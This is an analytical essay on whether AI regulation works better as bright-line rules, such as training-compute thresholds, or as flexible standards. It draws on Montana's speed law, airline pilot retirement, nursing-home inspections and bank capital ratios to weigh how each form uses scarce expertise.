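# Bright-line rules or flexible standards: how the form of AI regulation saves or spends expertise

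## What are rules and standards, and why does the choice affect how much expertise a regulator needs?

Legal theorists divide commands into rules and standards. A rule, often called a bright-line rule, is a command whose content the lawmaker fixes before anyone acts, so applying it takes a measurement or a yes-or-no check. "Do not exceed 55 mph" is a rule. A standard is a command in general terms, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", and someone has to decide what it means in each case. (Engineers also use "standard" for a published technical specification, which is a different meaning.) The choice between rules and standards has become a practical problem in AI regulation. An agency with few experts may hope to rely on a precise rule that anyone can apply, whereas a standard would require skilled judgment each time.

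Under the 55 mph limit, the driver has to read a sign and a speedometer, the officer needs a radar gun, and the court needs the officer's reading. None of them has to know whether 55 is a safe speed on that stretch of road. Under the "reasonable speed" law, the driver must judge what speed is safe at the wheel, the officer at the roadside, and the jury months later, and they may well reach different answers.

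Montana's speed law in the 1990s was a standard, and the Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) shows how it was applied. Instead of setting a numerical limit, the statute required a speed no greater than was "reasonable and proper under the conditions", taking into account traffic, brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the grade and width of the highway, its surface and the view ahead. In March 1996 a highway patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 mph and gave him a ticket. It was daylight, the road was dry and there was almost no traffic. The officer thought 85 was unsafe because the road was narrow and hilly, with curves, no shoulders and an occasional frost heave. He had looked at the tires but apparently not at the brakes, and he offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. Stanko, who drove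 some 50,000 miles a year and testified that he had never had an accident, thought 85 was fine, but two juries convicted him.

On appeal, the judges asked the state's Attorney General what speed would have been lawful. He could not give a number and said it would depend on the conditions, the officer's judgment and perhaps, in the end, a jury. About 190 officers patrolled the state's roads, with no guidelines on exactly when a speed became an offense. The court struck the provision down as too vague for a criminal law, because drivers could not know in advance what it prohibited.

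The Montana Supreme Court also observed that finding a reasonable speed on that road would have required someone to calculate sight distances and stopping distances for the particular car. Highway department engineers normally do this work and then put up signs. The court thought the average driver unqualified to do it, and thought police officers should not have to. But the decision rested on fair notice, and the judges wrote that the law would have failed even with qualified officers. They also left in place the state's offenses of careless and reckless driving, which are standards too, so the case does not prove that standards fail in general.

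Montana went back to numeric speed limits after the ruling. Deseret News' *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn* reported a fixed interstate limit of 75 mph, and the Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (2023) sets it at 80 mph outside the larger urban areas. The Montana Code Annotated's *Establishment of special speed zones and temporary special reduced speed limits* (2026) also provides for special limits where a state commission finds, after an "engineering and traffic investigation", that the general limit is higher or lower than is reasonable or safe. The law still uses the word "reasonable", but specialists now assess what is reasonable once for a stretch of road, instead of leaving each driver to guess.

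### What a number leaves out

A speed limit uses speed, which is easy to measure, as a proxy for danger, which is what the lawmaker cares about. Danger also depends on ice, brakes, eyesight and much else, so the limit will sometimes give the wrong result. A rule is over-inclusive when it prohibits harmless cases, such as a careful driver doing 60 on an empty, dry highway, and under-inclusive when it allows harmful ones, such as a driver doing 50 on ice with worn brakes.

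*Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives a more serious example. A town wants to stop revelers from keeping their neighbors awake when they could easily avoid it, so it bans noise above 100 decibels in residential areas after 10 p.m. A reveler who plays his stereo at 99 decibels beside an open window, six inches from a sleeping neighbor, has complied with the rule. The rule may even make things worse if other people learn to turn the volume up to just under the limit. Some mismatches between a rule and its purpose matter less. A ban on leaving any garbage in a park also covers garbage that would rot harmlessly, but carrying it home takes the picnicker very little effort.

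Standards avoid these errors only if people apply them correctly. Korobkin points out that judges and officials make mistakes, or reasonably decline to spend a lot of money on getting a small case exactly right, so a standard can be over- or under-inclusive as applied. The regulated person also has to apply the standard before any official does, and people tend to read ambiguous facts in their own favor. Most drivers, for example, will conclude that their own speed is reasonable.

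How much work a standard creates for the regulated person depends on what it refers to. In another of Korobkin's examples, a manufacturer wants to put a by-product in a landfill near houses. If the standard permits disposal "where reasonable", the firm probably has to study the health risks, the neighborhood and the cost of the alternatives, which requires someone like a toxicologist. If the standard instead requires only what others in the trade do, the firm can copy them without that expertise.

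### Degrees of precision, and complexity

Most real laws fall between a pure rule and a pure standard. Korobkin describes the two forms as the ends of a spectrum and shows how a law can move along it. A speed limit is still a rule if courts occasionally excuse a driver who speeds to get a sick friend to the hospital, but it becomes close to a standard if they excuse drivers often and unpredictably. Precedent can move a law in the other direction. If landlords must provide "habitable" apartments, a court may hold that an apartment without heat is not habitable. Once later courts treat that holding as binding, the standard has become a rule on heating. A list of factors like Montana's falls between the two forms but nearer to a standard, because it names the relevant facts without fixing their weights.

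The word "precise" can blur two properties of a law. Precision is how much of the law's content the lawmaker settles before people act, and complexity is how many distinctions the law draws. The economist and law professor Louis Kaplow (1992) separates the two in *Rules Versus Standards*. His running example is a law against releasing hazardous substances into the water supply. A rule lists the substances, while a standard forbids releasing anything "hazardous" and leaves a court to decide, after the release, whether the substance was. The two differ in when the law's content is settled, whereas the length of the list is a matter of complexity. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, instead uses "precision" for the amount of detail.

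Kaplow argues that rules can be more detailed than standards, though people often assume that rules are crude and standards subtle. Tax codes draw far more distinctions than a jury would if simply asked what a taxpayer ought to pay. In an ordinary negligence suit over a modest sum, neither side commissions many expert studies, and the court spends little time on the case. A standard allows an expert inquiry into everything relevant but doesn't provide the experts to conduct it. A detailed rule can incorporate a great deal of specialist work that the people applying it never have to repeat.

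The wording of a law is also an unreliable guide to how precise it is. On Kaplow's account, an open ban on dangerous substances works almost exactly like a list of banned substances if everyone knows that courts will follow a recent government study of which substances are dangerous. The scientists who wrote the study have supplied the law's content in advance, even though no legislator put it in the statute.

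### Diver's three tests

Colin Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), proposed three tests for comparing one wording of a legal command with another. A command is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that everyone in the relevant community accepts. It is accessible if people can apply it to a concrete situation without excessive difficulty or effort. It is congruent if the results match the policy behind it.

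Diver applied the tests to the retirement of airline pilots. Suppose the aim is for pilots to stop flying once the expected cost of their accidents exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. One version of the rule bars pilots from flying commercial airplanes after they turn 60. Another bars any pilot who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident". The most elaborate version uses tables to list every combination of age, experience, weight, blood pressure, heart rate, eyesight and other measurements that disqualifies a pilot.

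A clerk with a birth certificate can apply the age-60 wording. It is transparent and accessible but less congruent, because it grounds many pilots who could safely go on flying and may keep some who should stop. The "unreasonable risk" wording looks congruent, but an examiner may have to make as many separate inquiries as the tables contain to answer what seems to be a single question, and two examiners may disagree. The tables are objective and might sort pilots well, but they are hard to use, and someone with a lot of medical knowledge has to fill them in first.

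Transparency, then, mostly saves legal skill, since nobody has to argue over what "sixtieth birthday" means. Accessibility saves technical skill when the rule is applied. Congruence suffers when a regulator achieves the other two with little expertise, and restoring it takes more. Diver considered softening the age limit with an exception for healthy sixty-year-olds and found no way to write one without a drawback. "Reasonably healthy" is vague. A test of lifting 150 pounds and running five miles in 40 minutes is clear, but it measures the wrong thing. If the agency hears individual requests for exemption instead, it takes on much of the work the age limit was meant to avoid. Adding a list of factors to the standard does not help much while their meanings and weights stay open, the same gap the Montana judges found in their state's speed law.

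The age limit was a real rule, adopted in 1959 by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air safety regulator. The FAA conceded that the available data did not identify a specific age at which flying became dangerous. It then denied every petition for an exemption without a hearing, which must have been a large part of why the rule took little work to administer. After years of lobbying by the pilots' union, Congress ordered a medical study. The panel found no convincing medical evidence for setting the limit at 60 or any other particular age. It also found no physical or performance test that predicted a pilot's decline well enough to replace age, and it recommended keeping the rule. Diver accepted that age was a crude proxy but saw no use in complaining about it until someone had a better predictor.

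Diver was less sure that the case for the rule had stayed the same. In 1959 airlines were introducing jets, and even experienced pilots needed extensive retraining, so early retirement wasted little. By 1983 no similar change was expected, and the pilots' union put the cost of training a new pilot at $250,000. But 500 to 1,000 pilots a year were now reaching 60, which made individual assessments a much bigger job. Diver narrowly favored keeping the age limit. The limit had spared the FAA from examining pilots one by one, but judging whether it still made sense took a panel of specialists.

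### Scope, duty and training compute

Most laws have at least two parts that a drafter can write as either a rule or a standard. The scope is who or what the law covers, and the duty is what the covered party must do. Montana's old speed law covered every person driving a vehicle on a public highway, which anyone could check. Only the duty was open, and Stanko's case was entirely about that. The "habitable apartment" law is similar, since it is usually obvious who is a landlord but often arguable what is habitable. A drafter can also do the reverse and attach an exact duty, such as filing a form within 30 days, to a vague class like "operators of dangerous facilities". With a bright-line scope, a regulator short of experts knows whom to watch, but it gets no help judging whether those parties have behaved well unless the duty is a rule too.

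The best-known bright lines in AI law concern scope, and they are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training means running enormous quantities of data through the model and adjusting its internal numbers a little at a time. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP measures an amount of work, not a speed. The totals are usually written as powers of ten, and 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. A chip performing 10^15 operations every second would need more than 300 years to perform 10^25, while ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days. A compute threshold is a legal line drawn at some amount of training compute, such as the 10^25 FLOP in European Union law or the 10^26 in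 California's.

Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do and what harm might follow, just as age stood in for a pilot's health. The comparison with Montana's roads fits less well, because highway engineers can calculate a stopping distance and had been posting speed signs for decades. Whoever sets a compute threshold in FLOP has to know how compute relates to danger, and someone has to notice if that relation changes. Does a bright line remove the need for experts, or does it move the need to another time and another person?

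## When is a precise rule cheaper than judging each case?

A rule tends to take more work to write than a standard, because the lawmaker has to decide in advance what the law requires. Under a standard, people do some of that work when they decide how to behave, and officials or judges do it again when they decide whether someone broke the law, so a standard tends to take more work to obey and apply.

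Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, compared rules and standards by their total cost, and expected to find rules mostly where the regulated conduct varies little from case to case. Kaplow showed that the choice also depends heavily on how often the conduct occurs. He used the example of a law against releasing hazardous substances. If thousands of dry cleaners pour the same solvent down the drain, commissioning a new toxicology study for each of them would be wasteful, so the legislature should pay for one study and write the result into the law. If one laboratory might someday use an obscure chemical, it makes more sense to wait and see whether the case comes up.

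The argument reduces to a short formula. Let N be the number of decisions an agency makes under the law. F_rule and F_standard are the one-time costs of writing the rule and the standard, and c_rule and c_standard are the costs of deciding a single case under each. The rule costs F_rule + N × c_rule in total, and the standard costs F_standard + N × c_standard. The totals are equal when

N = (F_rule − F_standard) / (c_standard − c_rule)

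The top of the fraction is the extra work of writing the rule, and the bottom is the work the rule saves in each case. If the agency decides more cases than the value of this fraction, the rule takes less work overall than judging each case.

Suppose writing a rule takes 2,000 expert-days (one expert working for one day), because specialists have to study the problem and choose the line, while writing a standard takes 200. Each decision then takes 1 expert-day under the rule and 60 under the standard. The rule takes 1,800 more expert-days to write but saves 59 on each decision, so it breaks even at about 31 decisions. An agency that decides only five cases uses 2,005 expert-days with the rule and 500 with the standard. An agency that decides 300 uses 2,300 with the rule and 18,200 with the standard. These numbers are invented, and field evidence is needed to show whether real agencies have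 saved anything like this.

### What it costs people to learn the law

Most conduct never reaches an official, but people still need to know whether it is legal, and Kaplow also counts the cost of finding out. A firm or its lawyer can look up the answer under a rule, but under a standard the lawyer has to predict what a court would decide, which may mean doing much of the court's analysis in advance.

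Suppose, in the same invented example, that 200 firms take advice before they act, and that the advice takes ten expert-days per firm under the standard and half a day under the rule. The rule saves the firms 1,900 expert-days in total, which exceeds the 1,800 extra days the agency spent writing it, even before the agency decides any cases. But those savings go to the firms. If the agency considers only its own staff's time and expects few cases, it will choose the standard, even though the rule takes fewer expert-days overall.

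Some people will not pay for legal advice. They act on a guess, and a law they have not understood does little to change what they do. Kaplow argues that because rules usually cost less to learn, people are more likely to follow a rule than a standard whose content is decided only after they act.

In *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, the law professor Eric Posner (son of Ehrlich's co-author, Richard Posner) considers how a legislature should choose between a rule and a standard for an action that might cause accidents. If nobody learns the law in either form, the legislature compares the cost of writing the rule with the cost of judging each accident, multiplied by the number of accidents it expects. With few accidents and a competent court, the standard is the better choice. If everybody takes legal advice in either form, the legislature must also include the total cost of that advice.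 If people will learn a rule but not a standard, it must also count the accidents prevented by better precautions as a benefit of the rule. The population is probably a mixture, so the choice depends on the size of each group and how much each gains from being informed.

AI developers are likely to be a similar mixture. A company that spends enormous sums on training a model will hire lawyers and safety specialists under any law. A five-person firm that adapts someone else's model might check a numerical threshold but is much less likely to commission a study of what "reasonable care" requires. So a rule is probably more informative for small firms, including the many that mainly need to know that the law does not apply to them.

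### When precedent does the writing

Precedent can turn a standard into a rule, as in the example of heating in "habitable" apartments, after which similar cases take less work to decide. Kaplow points out that the court has then done the work the legislature would otherwise have done. By waiting, the legislature avoids studying cases that never arise. But everyone who acts before the first decision must do so without its guidance.

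Precedent can greatly increase the number of decisions needed before a rule saves expert time. If the first ten decisions under the standard still take 60 expert-days each, but precedent cuts later ones to 10 days each, the break-even point rises from 31 decisions to about 145.

Earlier rulings can guide later cases only if the cases resemble one another and the decisions are public. A ruling that a certain solvent is hazardous settles the matter for every firm that uses it, but finding that one AI model had adequate safeguards might settle very little about the next model, which could have different abilities and users. If most disputes end in private settlements, there may be hardly any precedent to follow.

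### How long the line has to last

An agency doesn't benefit from a rule that goes out of date before enough cases arrive. The rule in the example has to stay valid for 31 decisions, which takes about two and a half years at 12 decisions a year and about five weeks at 300.

Specialists also have to check the rule and revise it. With 12 decisions a year, the rule saves 708 expert-days annually. If upkeep takes more than that each year, the agency never recovers the expert time it first put into the rule. With 300 decisions a year, the rule saves 17,700 expert-days, enough for quite frequent revision.

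Fon and Parisi's *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules* models how frequency of use and obsolescence affect how specific a law should be. The lawmaker chooses the level of detail that maximizes the law's value to people, minus the cost of writing it and the cost of deciding cases under it. More detail costs more to write, but it makes each use of the law more valuable and each decision cheaper. The lawmaker should keep adding detail until the cost of writing any more would exceed the gain across all the law's uses. More detail is justified when the law will be used more often. Less is justified when the regulated activity changes faster, because detail loses value as circumstances change. Less is also justified when the law is hard to amend, for instance because changing one provision means renegotiating a whole code or reassembling a political majority.

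They also consider a booming area of law, where cases become more frequent while the activity changes faster. More frequent cases favor a rule and faster change favors a standard, so the better form depends on which effect is larger. AI law seems to fit this description. For a compute threshold, the choice will depend largely on how quickly measurements show compute becoming a less accurate proxy for what the rule is meant to capture.

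As evidence, Fon and Parisi counted the provisions in European civil codes. The French code of 1804 had 387 provisions on contracts and sales but only five on torts, the part of the law that covers accidents and other civil wrongs. The German code of 1900 had 30 on torts, and a 2004 draft of a European code had 62. They argue that industrialization was changing the causes of accidents so quickly that detailed tort rules would soon have been obsolete, and that the pace of change later slowed. The pattern is suggestive, but the explanation came after the fact, and a count of provisions measures length at least as much as precision. Their example of agency law, which covers one person acting on behalf of another, fits poorly. They write that its rules became more numerous as commercial life settled down, but there were 26 in the French code, 17 in the German code, 14 in an Israeli draft of 2004,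 and 48 in the European draft.

### Adding the cost of mistakes

The formula so far assumes that rules and standards lead to equally good decisions. A rule can cover cases it shouldn't or miss cases it should cover, and people applying a standard can judge badly. The formula can account for these mistakes by adding their average cost per decision to the cost of making the decision.

Suppose the rule gets one case in ten wrong, the standard gets one in thirty wrong, and each mistake does damage worth 300 expert-days. Mistakes then add an average of 30 expert-days per decision under the rule and 10 under the standard. The rule's advantage per decision falls from 59 expert-days to 39, and the break-even point rises from 31 decisions to 47. If each mistake does damage worth 1,000 expert-days instead, the rule is worse by an average of about 8 expert-days per decision, so it never breaks even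 and a higher caseload increases the loss. At these error rates, the rule loses its advantage per decision once a mistake does damage worth 885 expert-days.

Frequency favors a rule only if the rule's additional mistakes cost less than the expert work it saves. The cost of a mistake also depends on what happens to a firm that crosses the line. Over-inclusion costs very little if the firm only has to file a form, but it could be very expensive if the firm has to withdraw a product. The cost of under-inclusion is harder to estimate because it depends on the harm that a missed case causes.

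### Scope and duty in AI law

Only a few companies build frontier models, the most capable models of their time, and these models differ from one another and from their predecessors. If an agency had to decide each year whether the safeguards on ten of them were good enough, then at the invented costs above it would need about three years to recover the cost of a detailed rule on safeguards. The rule would also have to suit models that nobody had built when the experts wrote it. Because the cases are few, varied and change quickly, they favor a standard for this duty.

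Deciding which models are in scope, by contrast, favors a rule because the screening is frequent and repetitive. Before an agency can examine the ten, someone has to find them among all the models on the market, the great majority of which are nowhere near the frontier. If 3,000 new models appear in a year and each takes 60 expert-days to assess, screening them takes 180,000 expert-days, or more than 800 people working full time. At one expert-day each, about 14 people could do it. In practice, developers would do much of the screening themselves, which is another reason to give them a test they can apply quickly.

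The scope line determines how many cases reach the people applying the standard. A cautious legislator may want to set it low to miss fewer dangerous models, but every harmless model above the line then takes up 60 expert-days unless the agency can dismiss it quickly. A low line therefore uses much less expert time if crossing it triggers only a notification rather than a full assessment.

The case for an open duty is weaker for businesses that use AI models than for the companies that build the most advanced ones. Thousands of employers might use similar software to sort job applications, for example. They face much the same questions repeatedly, and few have specialists on staff. Precise rules could soon save more expertise than they take to write, even in place of the open duty.

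### What if there are no experts to hire?

This comparison assumes that an agency can buy more expert time. A regulator might reply that it can't hire the people it needs at any salary it can offer. Suppose it has five experts, each working 220 days a year, and can't hire a sixth. They could decide 1,100 cases a year under the rule but only 18 under the standard. Under the standard, the nineteenth case would have to wait or go to someone who isn't qualified to decide it, so cost would no longer be the useful measure.

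But writing the rule would first take 2,000 expert-days, occupying all five experts for nearly two years. An agency without enough experts to apply a standard may not have enough to write a good rule either. If non-specialists write it, the work will take fewer expert-days, but the rule will probably lead to more mistakes.

The rule still has an advantage because writing it is a temporary job, while deciding cases takes permanent staff. An engineer who would never leave a company for a government career might serve on a panel for three months, as medical specialists did when Congress wanted to know whether airline pilots should retire at 60. An agency can also copy a number from another country with little work, though it copies any mistakes too. The advantage shrinks if the rule goes out of date quickly, because a panel that has to meet every few months is hardly different from permanent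 staff.

Fon and Parisi reach opposing conclusions about how the skill of the people deciding cases should affect the law. They remark that skilled judges can decide complex cases with less effort, which justifies less specific laws as the world grows more complex. By the same reasoning, an agency with unskilled staff should want more detailed rules. For specialized courts, however, their equations imply that more specialization calls for more specific laws, because they assume that a detailed text saves specialists more effort than it saves generalists. That assumption is plausible for tax judges reading a tax code, but it seems less likely to hold for an engineer assessing a model's safeguards, who may be most useful where the text leaves a question open.

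### What firms reveal when the regulator waits

Kaplow assumes that a lawmaker who pays for research can find out what it needs to know. But the regulated firms hold some of that knowledge and may have reasons not to share it. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, modeled a regulator that knows the benefit of a precaution but not what it costs each firm. Their running example is the capital that banks must hold against losses. Some banks can raise capital cheaply enough that the benefit exceeds the cost, and others can't. The regulator has to choose one requirement for all of them.

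With a rule, the regulator sets the requirement before banks act, based on its best guess about the proportion of low-cost banks. With a standard, it tells banks to take due care, watches what they do, and then sets the requirement. Banks that have done too little must pay an additional adjustment cost to catch up, while those that have done too much can cut back, also at some cost.

When there are many small banks, waiting can work well. A bank with low costs infers that other banks probably have low costs too, so it expects a strict requirement and raises its capital early, while a bank with high costs expects leniency and holds off. The regulator counts how many have acted, which gives it information that a hearing would not reliably provide. In one numerical example, the precaution brings a benefit of 0.5 and costs 0.1 for a low-cost bank and 1 for a high-cost one, with an adjustment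 cost of 0.05. The proportion of low-cost banks is equally likely to be anything from none to all. The precaution costs 0.55 on average, more than its benefit, so the best rule is not to require it, and the gain is zero. Under the standard, the regulator requires the precaution if more than 55 percent of banks have already taken it, and the expected gain is 0.076 per bank. If the regulator starts with a better idea of the proportion, the gain falls to 0.046 because there is less to learn.

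The result depends on adjustment being cheap. If adjustment costs more than a low-cost bank pays for the precaution, both kinds of bank behave the same way at the start, so the regulator learns nothing by watching them.

A single large bank behaves differently because it knows that the regulator will base the requirement on its conduct alone. If adjustment is expensive, the bank can do very little and count on the regulator to conclude that forcing a change now would cost more than it was worth. The regulator would have done better to commit to a rule, at least if the bank's costs were probably low. A standard can still be better when adjustment costs are moderate. The bank then takes the precaution at first to avoid being ordered to catch up later. If the regulator settles on a lenient requirement, a high-cost bank cuts back and a low-cost bank does not, so each does what is best overall.

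Frontier AI has a handful of large developers, so it is closer to the case of a single bank. A developer might finish an expensive training run with weak safeguards, expecting that no agency would make it start again. This tactic is less likely to work against an open duty if safeguards are easy to add to a finished model, because the threat to require them is then more believable.

Kotowski and colleagues assume that the regulator has already paid for its research and that enforcement is perfect and costs almost nothing, so their comparison doesn't account for the scarcity of experts. They also assume that nobody evades a rule. Real firms can lobby before a limit is set and then stay just under it. The model therefore shows only that a firm can't soften a rule already in place by holding back on precautions. Kotowski and colleagues suggest that a mixture may be better than either form. With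 three possible levels of precaution, for example, a regulator could prohibit the lowest by rule and choose between the other two after seeing what firms do.

### Where would the numbers come from?

To choose between a rule and a standard on these grounds, a legislature would have to estimate the cost of writing a rule, the cost of enforcing a standard, the price of legal advice, the number of cases and the damage from mistakes. Eric Posner doubts that it could do so without defeating the purpose. If it held hearings and commissioned studies until it had every relevant figure, it would also know what the law should require, and might as well write the rule. On that view, a fully informed legislature would never pass a standard. If it commissioned a narrower study, only to choose between the two forms, it would first have to decide whether that study was worth the money, which would raise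 the same problem again, without end. Relying on what legislators already know doesn't obviously help, because it is unclear why they would know enough to choose the form of a law but not its content.

Posner accepts that this objection to economic reasoning is old and not fatal, but he thinks it is especially awkward here because the analysis is meant to save lawmakers effort. He also observes that legislatures and courts mostly imitate earlier laws and decisions, which is not how Kaplow's model suggests they would behave.

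Choosing between a rule and a standard often doesn't require accurate figures. If the break-even point is around 31 decisions and a legislator expects either three or 3,000, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of five still leads to the right choice. A legislator can also count the companies that train frontier models without being able to judge whether any of their models is safe, and so can know enough to choose the form of a regulation without knowing enough to choose its content. This works for estimating how often decisions will arise, but much less well for estimating how long a line will stay valid or how serious its mistakes will be. Those figures depend on the technology, so a legislator would need specialists to estimate them.

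## Have precise rules saved expertise in other fields?

The break-even argument assumes that a decision takes less skilled work under a rule than under a standard, but few researchers have checked this. A survey published by the UK government found little empirical work comparing rule-based with goal-based regulation, and noted that most real systems mix the two. The most direct evidence comes from nursing homes, because the United States and Australia inspected them for much the same things under very different kinds of law.

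### Nursing homes

By 1986 the American federal government had more than 500 requirements for nursing homes. States added their own, so most inspectors were checking more than a thousand. In 1987 Australia instead adopted 31 broad standards, including one requiring a "homelike environment" and another requiring staff to respect residents' dignity. In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) compared the two systems. They had expected Australian inspectors to disagree constantly, and at first they were embarrassed to show the standards to American regulators.

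Researchers tested the Australian system on a quota sample of 50 nursing homes in two states. An experienced nurse inspected each home at the same time as the official team of two or three, without discussing findings with them. The nurse and the team then each rated every standard as met, requiring action or requiring urgent action. On the standard for a homelike environment, their ratings matched in 88 percent of homes, and in 94 percent after they compared notes. When the researchers added the ratings into a total score for each home, the reliability coefficient was 0.93, where 1 means perfect agreement.

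The American results were worse but varied widely. In a Wisconsin project, federal inspectors visited 20 homes about a month after state inspectors. The two groups found 437 deficiencies and agreed on 8 percent of them. In 21 Tennessee homes, a second team arrived a day after the first and cited 25 percent of the regulations the first had cited. In New York and Massachusetts, two teams visited 13 homes together, and the second team found 84 percent of the deficiencies that the state team found. Because the second team also found many others, the two teams agreed on 58 percent of the total.

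These figures exaggerate the difference between the countries, because the American ones measure agreement only on the faults that inspectors found, while the Australian ones also count agreement that a home had met a standard. Suppose two American teams each cite a home for 20 of 500 requirements and have eight citations in common. They share only 8 of 32 citations, or a quarter, yet they agree on about 95 percent of the requirements. The Australian homes failed about 13 of the 31 standards on average. If two raters each failed a home on 13 standards and disagreed about four, they would share 11 of 15 failures, or 73 percent by the American measure. That is much better than Wisconsin or Tennessee, but not so far above the 58 percent in New York and Massachusetts. Braithwaite and Braithwaite acknowledge that all the samples were small and the designs flawed, and that their hypothesis might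 be wrong.

They found it convincing mainly because they had also watched 103 inspections. American inspectors couldn't keep a thousand requirements in mind, so they formed a general impression that something was wrong and then searched for a requirement to cite. One inspector might find a single requirement that fit a problem, while another found three. The team leader would mark the remaining requirements as met, often without reading them. Australian teams could discuss all 31 standards and had to explain each rating to the home's managers. The long American list was supposed to limit inspectors' discretion, but it gave them more choice about what to cite.

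Detailed inspection procedures also used up skilled time. Four American nurses spent 37 minutes debating whether group therapy counted as physical therapy, just to choose a sample of residents. The procedures were easy to game. If inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, staff could wheel in sleeping residents. Australian managers found inspections harder to game because they didn't know exactly what evidence the inspectors would look for.

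Sometimes a vague standard was easier to apply than it looked. Inspectors may never agree on what good food is, but they can ask the residents whether they like the food. A precise rule, though, could lead inspectors to disagree when it no longer served its purpose. In Chicago, a man and a woman had adjoining rooms with a shared toilet, which the regulations prohibited. Neither was able to use the toilet, and moving either person would have been upsetting. The inspector ignored the violation but warned the managers that another inspector might enforce the rule.

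Some evidence from within the United States also suggests that the number of requirements mattered. Two-person professional teams in Wisconsin used only 11 criteria to judge the quality of care, and their ratings had a reliability of 0.78. Those ratings had almost no relationship to the number of citations from government inspectors. So American professionals could agree about care when they had a short list. But Australia's standards were both broader and far fewer than the American requirements, and comparing the two countries can't separate the effects of these differences. The comparison is better evidence against a long rulebook than against a single numerical threshold.

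The American rules do not seem to have saved expertise. Tennessee's official teams averaged 8.7 people and included nurses, a pharmacist, a physiotherapist and a social worker. An Australian team of two or three spent an average of 6.5 hours in a home, although Australian homes were much smaller. Some of the work in Australia happened outside these visits. Governments, unions, consumers and the industry had negotiated the standards, and 93 percent of directors of nursing had taken a course on them.

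Inspectors can agree with each other and still miss problems. American inspectors systematically checked how staff gave out medicines and often found error rates of 10 percent or more, while Australian inspectors missed such errors. Braithwaite and Braithwaite concluded that the Australian process reliably found problems that "shallow digging" could expose. They thought Australia should adopt some of the American checks, such as watching staff treat residents.

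### Bank capital

Banking provides a test of a simple ratio against a complicated one. A bank's capital is, roughly, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. A risk-weighted ratio does the same but counts safer assets for less. A bank with $5 of capital and $100 of assets has a leverage ratio of 5 percent. If half of those assets are government bonds that count for nothing and the rest are loans that count in full, its risk-weighted ratio is 10 percent.

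The first international agreement on bank capital, Basel I, was 30 pages long and had five risk weights. A bank could calculate its capital ratio with pen and paper. Later versions let banks use their own risk models, and by Basel III, in 2010, the documents came to 616 pages. A large bank might need several million calculations. In *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) of the Bank of England asked whether the extra calculation had made the ratio better at identifying weak banks. Their title refers to how a dog catches a frisbee by keeping its angle of gaze roughly constant, without solving any equations.

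One study examined about 100 banks that had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. During the financial crisis, 37 of them failed, meaning they went into resolution (an official process for dealing with a failing bank) or needed government intervention. Before the crisis, the banks that later failed did not have significantly different risk-weighted capital ratios from the survivors, but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a difference that was statistically significant at the 1 percent level. The leverage ratio also predicted failure better when both measures were included in the same regression.

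The result reversed when Haldane and Madouros looked at about 8,500 American banks, most of them small. The risk-weighted ratio was a significant predictor of the 442 failures, while the leverage ratio was not. They offer two explanations. Small banks have simpler assets, so the risk weights may be more accurate. American banks were also already subject to a leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets.

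That second explanation is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people have a reason to manage it. A leverage ratio requires as much capital for a risky loan as for a safe bond. A bank close to the limit can therefore sell the bond and make the loan, which usually pays more, without changing its ratio. Banks can game risk weights too. According to a 2013 speech published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Basel I's crude weights were replaced with more complicated ones partly out of concern that banks had responded to them by moving risk into assets with low weights.

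Bankers have used similar data to argue against the leverage ratio. American Banker's *Setting the record straight on why leverage ratio must change*, an opinion piece, describes research by the Clearing House, an industry group, on 8,000 American banks and about 400 failures. When the analysis included both the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio, banks with higher leverage ratios were more likely to fail. Riskier assets are a simpler explanation for this than any danger from extra capital. Suppose two banks both have risk-weighted ratios of 10 percent, but one has a leverage ratio of 4 percent and the other 8 percent. The second bank's assets must have twice the average risk weight. The finding is therefore a good reason to keep some measure of risk, but it is a poor argument against requiring capital.

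Haldane and Madouros also tested how much data a complicated model needs. They estimated a model with five indicators of a bank's health on random samples of banks and used it to predict failures among the others. With a sample of 100 banks, the model did worse than assuming that every bank had the same chance of failing. Even with 1,000, it did worse than a single measure of liquidity (how much the bank held in cash and similar assets). A simple measure can be more accurate as well as less work, at least when there isn't much history to learn from.

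Someone still has to choose the number in a precise rule. Basel III set the minimum leverage ratio at 3 percent. Haldane and Madouros calculated that the largest banks would have needed more than 7 percent to guard against failure in the financial crisis, and that a threshold of about 4 percent would have separated failed banks from survivors with the fewest errors. They wanted the leverage ratio used alongside the risk-weighted one, so that banks could not easily game either. They also still wanted skilled supervisors, but fewer and much more experienced ones, working from a shorter rulebook. Britain had one financial regulator for every 11,000 finance workers in 1980 and one for every 300 in 2011, and Haldane and Madouros doubted that hiring still more would help.

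### Silicon Valley Bank and the asset-size line

A minimum leverage ratio imposes a duty on banks, but American law also uses asset thresholds to set scope, as compute thresholds do in AI regulation. These determine which banks face stricter requirements and closer supervision. After the financial crisis, Congress set the main threshold at $50 billion. In 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, apply stricter requirements to banks with at least $100 billion. The Fed also raised its own threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank grew quickly, passed $100 billion in early 2021 and failed on March 10, 2023.

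In a review published seven weeks after the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first, but also its own supervisors. They had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had done too little about those they found. The review lets readers examine what the higher line changed separately from what supervisors did with the powers they had.

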